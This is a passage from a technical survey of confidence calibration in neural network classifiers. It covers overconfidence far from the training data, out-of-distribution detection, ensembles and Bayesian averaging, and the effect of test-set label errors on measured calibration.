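Other losses reduced accuracy more. Training VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with the Brier score as the loss halved the ECE to 6.5%, but accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.9%. Networks trained with focal loss averaged only 66.1% accuracy on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 42 points between runs, which suggests that training failed completely in at least one of them. Mukhoti and colleagues saw no such failures with their networks and datasets, so the effect of these losses on accuracy seems to depend heavily on the setting.

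Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also found underconfident networks. Focal loss made ResNet-110 underconfident on CIFAR-100. Socrates Loss made a pretrained vision transformer underconfident, with an accuracy of 91.8% and an ECE of 5.3%. They conclude that modern networks are not inevitably overconfident and that the choice of loss can reverse overconfidence.

Temperature scaling worsened the ECE of networks trained with Socrates Loss in all seven settings, for example raising it from 0.8% to 7.3% on Food-101. The paper attributes this to temperature scaling being designed to correct overconfidence, but a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, and a temperature of 1 would have left the ECE unchanged. The increase may instead come from how the temperature was chosen, so it isn't good evidence that networks trained with such losses can't be recalibrated.

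## Inputs far from the training data

A softmax has no "none of these" option, so if an input belongs to none of the classes, every answer is wrong. Even if a digit classifier assigns 0.1 to each digit, the lowest confidence possible, that is too high, because its accuracy on such inputs is zero. Real networks are often far more confident. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, one network gave random noise an average confidence of 77%.

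*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a common family of networks, confidence approaches 1 as the input moves ever farther from the training data in almost any direction.

### Why confidence approaches 1

The theorem covers ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive signal unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The other steps in these networks are weighted sums plus constants (including convolutions) and pooling, which takes the average or maximum of neighbouring signals.

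For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as this on/off pattern and the positions that any max pooling selects stay the same, the network is an affine function, so each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of patterns and selections, and they divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves along a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From that point on, the logit of class k is

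f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for class k in that region and a_k is a constant. The gap between any two logits therefore changes linearly with α. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of all the others, and its softmax output tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.1 per unit of distance:

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
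| 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k in any region, since the gap between their logits would then stop growing. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The theorem also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest v_k · x. The proof does not depend on the training data, so the result holds for a network with random weights and for one that is perfectly calibrated on its test set.

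Temperature scaling doesn't change the limit. A temperature of 2.5 would slow the gap's growth in the example from 0.1 to 0.04 per unit, so confidence would reach 0.99995 at a distance of 250 instead of 100.

Some other classifiers do become unsure far away. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples the bumps have faded, so every logit is near 0 and every class gets about 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that each output is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

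r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here γ sets how fast the bumps fade, and A is the largest total difference in bump heights between two classes. With γ = 1, A = 100 and ten classes, every output is within 0.01 of 0.1 beyond a distance of about 2.6.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower confidence on unfamiliar images through training, with a method they called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). They made noise images from random pixels or from training images with shuffled pixels, then blurred them and restored the contrast. Half of each training batch was ordinary images with the usual cross-entropy loss. The other half was noise images, for which the loss was the logarithm of the highest class probability. This loss is lowest when all classes get the same probability.

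A network can learn to be unsure about these noise images but still be confident about slightly different ones. A second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore searches near each noise image for the version the network is most confident about and trains on that instead. The search can change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table gives the mean confidence of three residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" is noise altered to raise confidence, using a longer search than the one used in training. "Adversarial photographs" are CIFAR-10 test images with small changes chosen to mislead the network.

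| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

ACET lowered confidence on noise to almost the minimum of 0.1 without raising the test error, which was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with ACET. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which the network was not trained on, but it made no useful difference on photographs of other objects or of classrooms. Hein and colleagues found it harder to reduce confidence on images whose structure resembles the training data, which are the images a photograph classifier is likely to receive.

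Unfamiliar inputs can cause a large calibration error even if they are a minority. If one in five inputs to the ordinary CIFAR-10 network were a house number, its overall accuracy would drop from 91% to 73%, but its mean confidence only from 0.95 to 0.92. The gap between them would grow from 0.04 to 0.19. With ACET, the gap would be 0.08.

An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies to it. To check this, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of random pixels and multiplied each by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They always found such a factor. The median factors were:

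| Trained on | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10^15 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

ACET moved the confident region much further away for MNIST, somewhat further for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and not at all for CIFAR-100. Most of the multiplied inputs are no longer images, because their pixel values exceed the maximum. After the researchers brought the values back into the valid range, networks with ordinary training still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the inputs. For networks trained with ACET, the share was 50.2% on SVHN and at most 3.4% on the other three datasets.

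### Changing the network

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem in the limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the softmax and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. For ReLU networks, the extra class outweighs the original ones there. Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible weights, can also limit confidence far from the data.

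Many current networks fall outside the theorem because they contain layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size. Once an input is very large, making it larger hardly changes the rescaled signals. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that a single layer normalisation step keeps a network's output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every input. In the paper's experiments with small networks, the outputs of networks with layer normalisation levelled off outside the training range, while those of plain ReLU networks continued in a straight line.

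The proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers with a squared-error loss, so it doesn't directly cover softmax classifiers. Bounded outputs can also still produce high confidence. For example, limiting the logit gap between two classes to 10 still allows a confidence of 0.99995.

### Distant points and ordinary mistakes

The theorem describes what happens as an input's distance from the training data grows without limit. It doesn't explain why a network is confident when it mistakes one CIFAR-10 animal for another, since the misclassified photograph is no further from the training data than the ones the network gets right. The photograph may even lie close to the decision boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal. Confidence on these ordinary mistakes depends on the size of the logit gaps near the data, and training directly affects those gaps.

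The theorem also doesn't determine a classifier's confidence on an unfamiliar photograph. Pixel values are bounded, so nobody can brighten an image indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that their result doesn't directly apply to images. Their experiments show that high confidence is possible within the valid pixel range, but not that it is inevitable.

### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

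Pearce and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax confidence distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an average AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They attribute this to two properties that arise in networks without deliberate design.

One is the arrangement of the last layer. This layer computes each logit by comparing the network's final signals, or features, with a weight vector for the class. Ignoring the constants, which tend to be small,

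logit of class i = length of w_i × length of z × cos(angle between w_i and z)

where w_i is the weight vector and z the list of features. In trained networks, the weight vectors have similar lengths and point in roughly evenly spread directions. The features of each class cluster along its own vector, which leaves a lot of room between the clusters where confidence is low.

The layers of a deep network also learn to respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes and to discard everything else. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, or odd combinations of them, so its feature vector is shorter or points between the classes' weight vectors.

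Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula. Let m be the length of z and c the cosine of its angle to the nearest weight vector. If the vectors are perfectly spread and z is equally far from all the others, the confidence is, up to the scale of m,

1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−m × (1/(K − 1) + c)))

With ten classes, m = 10 and c = 1, this gives 0.9999. Halving the length lowers it to 0.97, and then reducing the cosine to 0.5 lowers it further to 0.70.

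They tested each property separately. A small network with its last layer fixed in various poor arrangements still classified three kinds of digit with about 99.5% accuracy, but became much worse at detecting pictures of clothing. To test the filter, they trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all looked noisy but had recognisable features of digits.

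This account also explains why diagrams with two input values can mislead. In two dimensions, an obvious way to make an unusual input is to scale up a training example, which also enlarges its features and raises confidence. A photograph of an unknown object is unusual in its content rather than its scale.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a similar tendency on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the share of each class in the training data. In networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, rotation or noise shrank the signals in the later layers, so the layers' built-in constants increasingly determined the output. These results are compatible with Hein's theorem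 because the paper's theoretical analysis limits the length of the input, which excludes the distant points the theorem covers.

The tendency has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that it could fail on adversarial inputs, and Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on images of house numbers.

### Where the defence fails

The argument depends most on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs lack the features of the known classes. Pearce and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, in which a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, confidently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots.

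To find out how often such overlap causes failures, they compared softmax uncertainty with a measure of how rare an input's features were among the training data. The AUROC was 88.4% for the entropy of the softmax output, which uses all the class probabilities, and 92.6% for rarity. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, which can assign high confidence to inputs with rare features or low confidence to ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points up to 100% to overlap, where unfamiliar inputs produce the same features as familiar ones. This figure also includes the effect of any flaws in their measure of rarity.

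The defence also depends on the training images being mostly unambiguous. In another 2021 study, Mukhoti, Kirsch and others added deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST. A network should be unsure about these digits too, so low confidence no longer distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The AUROC for detecting clothing was 84%, compared with about 94% when Pearce and colleagues used ordinary MNIST.

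Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures have no simple fix. A softmax expresses uncertainty about which known class is right, not about whether any of them is. They tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and other recent designs, using several scores computed from the logits. At a threshold that 95% of ordinary test images passed, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Familiar images that fit several classes were hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

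These results conflict with Pearce's less than they seem to. Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 85% on house numbers, yet 78% of the house numbers passed the same kind of threshold. A network can be less confident on most unfamiliar images, but not by enough for a threshold to reject them without also rejecting many familiar ones.

Larger networks learn more varied features, which reduces the overlap, but only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images by their features, using labelled examples of both. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was more than 5 points below a perfect score.

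*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still finds a long tail of overconfident predictions from standard networks on clearly unfamiliar inputs, and reports that its training method reduces them, including on ImageNet. Training a network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate on altered images of the classes it knows, which doesn't show up in tests on ordinary images. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on a large set of other photographs, its accuracy on such altered images fell by over 10%.

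## One network against an average of many

Networks from separate training runs can disagree about an input, and averaging their softmax outputs accounts for this disagreement. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.30, the average is 0.64.

Gal and Ghahramani warned in 2016 against reading a single network's softmax output as its confidence. Davis, Zhu and colleagues describe this argument in *Quantifying uncertainty in deep learning systems*, a guide Amazon published in August 2020. They report that Gal and Ghahramani found that passing a single estimate through the softmax gives high probabilities, while passing a whole distribution of estimates through it gives lower, more reasonable ones. Davis, Zhu and colleagues call the first result "deterministic overconfidence", because a network with one fixed set of weights is deterministic.

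AWS's *Deterministic overconfidence*, a web page with this part of the guide, states the idea as a conjecture about entropy. The entropy of a list of probabilities p is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes have the same probability. The conjecture is that

H(average output of many plausible networks) ≥ H(output of a single network)

With two classes, higher entropy always means lower confidence. The inequality compares two classifiers' uncertainty without using their accuracy, so it can't show by itself that either is overconfident. If the single network is already underconfident, an average with even lower confidence is worse calibrated.

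### When averaging lowers confidence

Something close to the conjecture follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages and curved functions. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of the average output is at least the average entropy of the members' outputs. Likewise, the confidence of the average output is never above the members' average confidence. A network picked at random from the group will therefore tend to be more confident than the average output.

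The average can be more confident than some of the networks in the group. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The average is 0.8, so replacing the third network with the average would raise confidence.

The single network in the conjecture may also lie near the middle of the plausible networks instead of being a random pick. With two classes, the softmax output depends only on the gap between the two logits, so we can compare the average of the outputs with the output at the average gap. Take two networks with gaps m + e and m − e. Their average output for the first class is

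1/2 + sinh(m) / (2 × (cosh(m) + cosh(e)))

where sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. If m is positive, the second term is positive, so the average stays above 0.5. As e grows, cosh(e) grows too and the average moves towards 0.5. Any symmetric spread of gaps consists of such pairs, so for two classes and a symmetric spread, averaging never raises confidence above the output at the mean.

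Davis and colleagues prove a two-class case in another way. They apply Jensen's inequality to the softmax curve, which is concave for positive gaps and convex for negative ones. This works when all the gaps have the same sign. When they don't, the curve is neither concave nor convex over the whole range, and the conjecture can fail:

| Logit gaps of the networks | Average of the outputs | Output at the average gap |
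|---|---|---|
| 7, −1 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, −7 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In the second row, one network's output differs sharply from those of the other four. That network pulls the average gap down to 0.2, but it can lower the average output by only about a fifth. The single output has a higher entropy than the averaged output (0.69 against 0.61), so the single network is less confident.

The conjectured inequality therefore doesn't always hold, but it often does in practice. Davis and colleagues compared entropies for a language model that classifies English sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. Averaged outputs had higher entropy than a single network's outputs on acceptable sentences, unacceptable sentences and sentences with random words added.

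### Three ways to average

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. People normally disable it after training, but MC dropout leaves it on. MC dropout runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and averages the softmax outputs. Davis and colleagues suggest 30 to 100 passes. The repeated passes add little memory but make each prediction much slower.

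A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it as a way to measure uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training data in a different random order. By default, they use five networks and average their probabilities with equal weight. They got worse results when they also trained each network on a random resample of the data, an older way to make networks differ. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data.

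Davis and colleagues explain why an ensemble might work better than MC dropout. Many different sets of weights fit the training data well, and networks trained from different starting points can end up far apart. MC dropout only produces variants of one solution, which tend to make similar predictions.

The Laplace approximation also starts from a trained network. Its last-layer version keeps the earlier layers fixed and replaces the last layer's weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values. The spread comes from the curvature of the training loss. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly raises the loss, because the data barely constrain the weights there. An assumption about how large weights usually are limits this width.

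For two classes, this gives the logit gap a mean m and a variance v for each input. A standard approximation of the averaged output is

1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

With a mean of 3, the output is 0.95 if the variance is 0 and about 0.75 if the variance is 16. The square root is always positive, so this correction keeps the sign of the gap, and therefore the answer, the same.

### Entropy and disagreement

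Averaging allows two diagnostics. The first is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the average output. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree:

mutual information = H(average output) − average of the members' H

A single deterministic network has a predictive entropy, but its mutual information is always 0 because it has nothing to disagree with. Here are three examples with two networks and two classes:

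| Probabilities of "cat" | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, both networks split their probability between two classes for the photograph. In the second, each assigns nearly all its probability to a different class. The average output is the same in both rows, so only the mutual information distinguishes them. People often use it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, since more training data would probably make the networks agree.

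If the photograph in the third row shows a dog, both networks are confidently wrong, and neither diagnostic detects the error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw such agreement when they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. They measured disagreement by summing each network's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average output. This sum equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of networks.

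Davis and colleagues measured disagreement in an ensemble of eight language models as the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. Median disagreement was about 0.06 for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected sentences, compared with 0.009 for rightly accepted sentences and 0.039 for rightly rejected ones. Disagreement therefore distinguished mistakes from correct decisions much better among accepted sentences than among rejected ones.

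### Keeping confidence below 1 far from the data

A single ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as the input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, a normal distribution over the weights can prevent this, even if it covers only the last layer.

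The logit gap still grows with distance, but so does the uncertainty about it. Suppose a network has a mean gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and that both grow in proportion when we scale up the input:

| Input multiplied by | Confidence of the single network | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.92 |

Once the variance is large, the 1 in the formula's square root hardly matters, and the corrected gap settles at m / √(πv/8), where the scale cancels out. For the last-layer version, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is at most

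1 / (1 + exp(−L / √(πλ/8)))

where L is the length of the vector of trained last-layer weights, and λ is the variance in the direction where the distribution is narrowest. The bound is always below 1, but it can be close to 1 if λ is small. The theorem therefore rules out complete certainty without guaranteeing low confidence.

In their experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues adjusted the width of the distribution to get high confidence on ordinary images and low confidence on random noise. They then tested networks on noise images multiplied by 2,000. The table shows the mean confidence in %, averaged over ten runs:

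| Trained on | Test images, single network | Test images, last-layer Laplace | Distant noise, single network | Distant noise, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 98.7 | 17.4 |
| SVHN | 98.5 | 93.2 | 98.7 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 74.6 | 99.5 | 5.9 |

The method worked very well on three datasets and hardly at all on MNIST. The MNIST result doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only two classes, but it weakens the paper's suggestion that the analysis also applies to more classes. A Laplace approximation of all the layers, which takes more computation, reduced confidence on the MNIST noise to 55.6%. Temperature scaling left confidence on noise at 98.4% or more for all four datasets.

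The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar images closer to the training data. On images of house numbers, last-layer Laplace lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%. But confidence on ordinary images fell too, so the AUROC for telling the two apart rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

In the two-class experiments, confidence on ordinary test images dropped much further. For the pair of MNIST digits hardest to tell apart, it fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. A network that is right on nearly all such digits would be badly underconfident at 79.4%.

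The last-layer method adds little computing time. For the CIFAR-10 network, it took 23 seconds to set up and raised the time for predicting the test set from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. The slower approximation took 151 seconds for the same predictions.

### What deep ensembles improve

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured how ensemble size affects results on ImageNet:

| Networks | Test error (%) | NLL |
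|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from ten networks came from the first five. Some of the drop in NLL is guaranteed, because an ensemble's NLL is never above the average of its members' NLLs. Suppose one network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 on average, but their average probability, 0.5, has a loss of 0.69. The benefit is largest when one network makes a confident mistake that the others don't share. The fall in test error isn't guaranteed, so it is better evidence that the networks complement each other.

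Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, whose classes they had not seen. Prediction entropy rose much faster as networks were added to an ensemble than as MC dropout passes were added. MC dropout still gave some letters a confidence close to 1. On a mix of digits and letters, its accuracy was low even among its most confident answers, while the ensemble did much better. Ensembles also did better when the networks were trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

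### Shifted data

Shifted data differ from the training data, for example because the photographs are blurred, even if they still belong to the known classes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods on such data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. The methods included MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with and without temperature scaling.

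Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions got stronger. The methods had similarly low calibration errors on slightly distorted images, but ensembles had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy on strongly distorted ones. Temperature scaling still helped, though its calibration error rose significantly with the distortion, and ensembles and MC dropout tended to do better.

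An ensemble's advantage over a single network probably isn't explained by its larger number of weights alone. Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer, and these were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original ones on moderately and strongly distorted images. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights of most layers, so the larger network was nearly the size of a five-network ensemble. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

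The results on other data were less uniform:

- On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, the best method was variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight during training. It was hard to get working on larger datasets, and the ranking of methods on MNIST didn't match the ranking elsewhere.
- On newsgroup posts, ensembles did best. They were the only method whose entropy was consistently higher on posts about subjects missing from the training data.
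- On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, ensembles were best at most levels of shift, but MC dropout had a better Brier score when more than 60% of the categorical values were random. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction at all.

Methods that treated only the last layer as uncertain did worse than a plain softmax on distorted images and on house numbers. On newsgroup data mixed with unfamiliar text, they were more confident in their mistakes. A year later, Kristiadi and colleagues got better results with a last-layer method, but they used a different approximation and tuned it on noise images. Treating only the last layer as uncertain therefore isn't enough in general, and the details of the approximation matter.

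Ensembles weren't immune to overconfidence either. On letters, most methods in the MNIST experiment gave high confidence, although every answer was wrong.

### Averaging probabilities or logits

An ensemble can average its members' probabilities, or it can average their logits and then apply the softmax. Averaging the logits gives the "output at the average gap" from the earlier example, so two networks with gaps of 7 and −1 would have a combined confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.63.

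Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared the two options in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, a 2022 workshop paper. They trained some networks with weak regularisation, which made them overconfident, and others with strong regularisation, which made them underconfident. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with five networks, in %:

| Networks | Accuracy | Confidence, probabilities averaged | Confidence, logits averaged | ECE, probabilities averaged | ECE, logits averaged |
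|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak regularisation | 89 | 89.4 | 96.2 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Strong regularisation | 90 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Strong regularisation, with MC dropout | 89 | 70.5 | 79.4 | 18.2 | 9.6 |

Averaging logits hardly changed the accuracy but raised confidence in all three cases. This made the ECE worse for the first ensemble and better for the other two. In the last row, averaging probabilities lowered confidence too far. Averaging probabilities can't raise confidence above the members' mean but often improves accuracy, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident.

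Averaging logits did the most harm on very noisy images, where every answer counted as a mistake. For five strongly regularised clothing classifiers with MC dropout, mean confidence on these images rose from 51% to 95%. Confidence on correctly classified images rose only from 76% to 84%, so it ended up lower than confidence on noise. The AUROC for separating the two fell from 85% to 42%, which is worse than random guessing.

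Noise can give a single network very large logits, which can then dominate an average of logits. Suppose five networks choose between two classes, and their logits for the first class minus those for the second are 30, −1, −1, −1 and −1. The average difference is 5.2, which gives the first class a confidence of 0.99, although four networks give the second class a higher probability. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the second class 0.58, because no network can contribute more than a fifth of the total.

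Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities when safety depends on finding the mistakes, even if averaging logits gives a lower ECE on ordinary test data. They didn't test whether temperature scaling would change this. When their probabilities were averaged, the five clothing classifiers without dropout still had a mean confidence of 81% on the noisy images.

### Where a plain softmax is good enough

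Averaging takes more computation and sometimes improves little. In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) compared a plain softmax with MC dropout on five datasets, including newsgroup posts, reviews and Wikipedia sentences that might need a citation. To save time, they used dropout only in the final part of the network, so the earlier layers ran only once per text. They then averaged 50 passes through the final part.

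With text features from the language model BERT, the ECEs of the two methods differed by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Removing the 40% of newsgroup posts each method was least sure about raised the F1 score on the rest, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, from 0.86 to 0.97 with softmax and to 0.95 with averaged dropout outputs. Using a different dropout score to choose which posts to remove, based on how often the passes chose each class, also gave an F1 score of 0.97. The dropout passes took at least ten times as long as the single pass, and more than eighty times as long on the newsgroup posts.

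The softmax became highly overconfident when Holm and colleagues added random noise to the newsgroup features, while MC dropout's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy. They conclude that a plain softmax can be enough if the classifier is accurate and computation is limited, but may be unreliable when accuracy is low. They didn't apply temperature scaling, which might have helped the softmax, or dropout throughout the network, which might have helped MC dropout.

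The result on noise differs from that of Ovadia and colleagues, who found that last-layer dropout did worse than a plain softmax on unfamiliar text. The two studies used different networks and different kinds of shift, so we can't tell whether the network or the shift explains the difference.

Davis and colleagues compared MC dropout and ensembles with the same number of passes per prediction. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to recognise acceptable sentences. One method ran a single model 100 times with dropout, and the other ran five models 20 times each. Both were slightly better than a plain softmax at finding sentences to set aside in the ordinary test data, but the methods did not differ noticeably on sentences from other textbooks. When the researchers added rare and foreign words to the sentences, both methods were clearly better than the softmax unless more than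 about 60% of the sentences were set aside.

The ensemble did about as well as MC dropout in this test, although it needed five times as much fine-tuning. Davis and colleagues suspect that the five models were too similar, because nearly all their weights started from the same pretrained values.

Their case study also shows how a decision rule can make an ensemble look better. A single model caught 52% of the unacceptable sentences when it accepted any sentence it gave at least a 0.5 probability of being acceptable. An ensemble of eight caught 69% at the same threshold, but it used the lowest of the eight probabilities, which makes sentences harder to accept. With its threshold raised to 0.88, the single model caught 87%. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that both methods send the same number of sentences to a human reviewer.

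## Mistakes that may be errors in the labels

The mistakes counted so far are answers that differ from the recorded label. If the label is wrong, a correct answer also counts as a mistake. Such a mistake often has high confidence, because the image supports the answer.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 60 of them with wrong labels. On those 60, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99. It also makes 40 real mistakes, each with a confidence of 0.60.

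| | Mistakes | Median confidence | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the recorded labels | 100 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| By the true labels | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Wrong labels can also make a network look overconfident when it isn't. Suppose a network gives 9,960 answers with a confidence of 0.99 or above. Of these, 9,900 match their labels and have a confidence of 0.999, and the other 60 are right but count as mistakes because their labels are wrong. A calibrated network with these confidences would make 10 or 11 mistakes. Measured against the recorded labels, this network makes 60 and looks clearly overconfident, but it actually makes none, so it is slightly underconfident in this range.

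Label errors can make up a larger share of a network's recorded mistakes when the network is more accurate. In the example, the 60 wrong labels account for 60% of the network's recorded mistakes. If a weaker network made 940 real mistakes on the same images, those labels would account for only 6% of its 1,000 recorded mistakes. For a perfect network, they would account for every recorded mistake.

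### How often test labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. They used a network's probabilities to estimate the number of wrong labels, then flagged that many examples, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeded that of the recorded class. Five online workers reviewed each flagged example. The example counted as a label error if fewer than three agreed with the recorded label.

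| Test set | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09 |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90 |

The flagged examples are roughly the network's most confident mistakes, so the table also shows how often such mistakes come from wrong labels. Wrong labels accounted for 15% of the flagged examples on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-10, 54% on ImageNet and 88% on the newsgroup posts.

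The last column gives lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20%.

Later estimates of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet are below 20% but well above 6%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images and draw a box around each object that people notice at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo (2026) compared these labels with a set from 2020, according to which 15.7% of the original labels were wrong. The two sets agreed on whether the original label was right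 for only 86% of the images, so the estimated error rate depends on who relabels the images.

Label errors are too rare to explain the earlier results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network made about 169 mistakes, with a mean confidence of 86%. Even if those mistakes included all 15 confirmed label errors, each with 100% confidence, removing those 15 would lower the mean only to about 85%.

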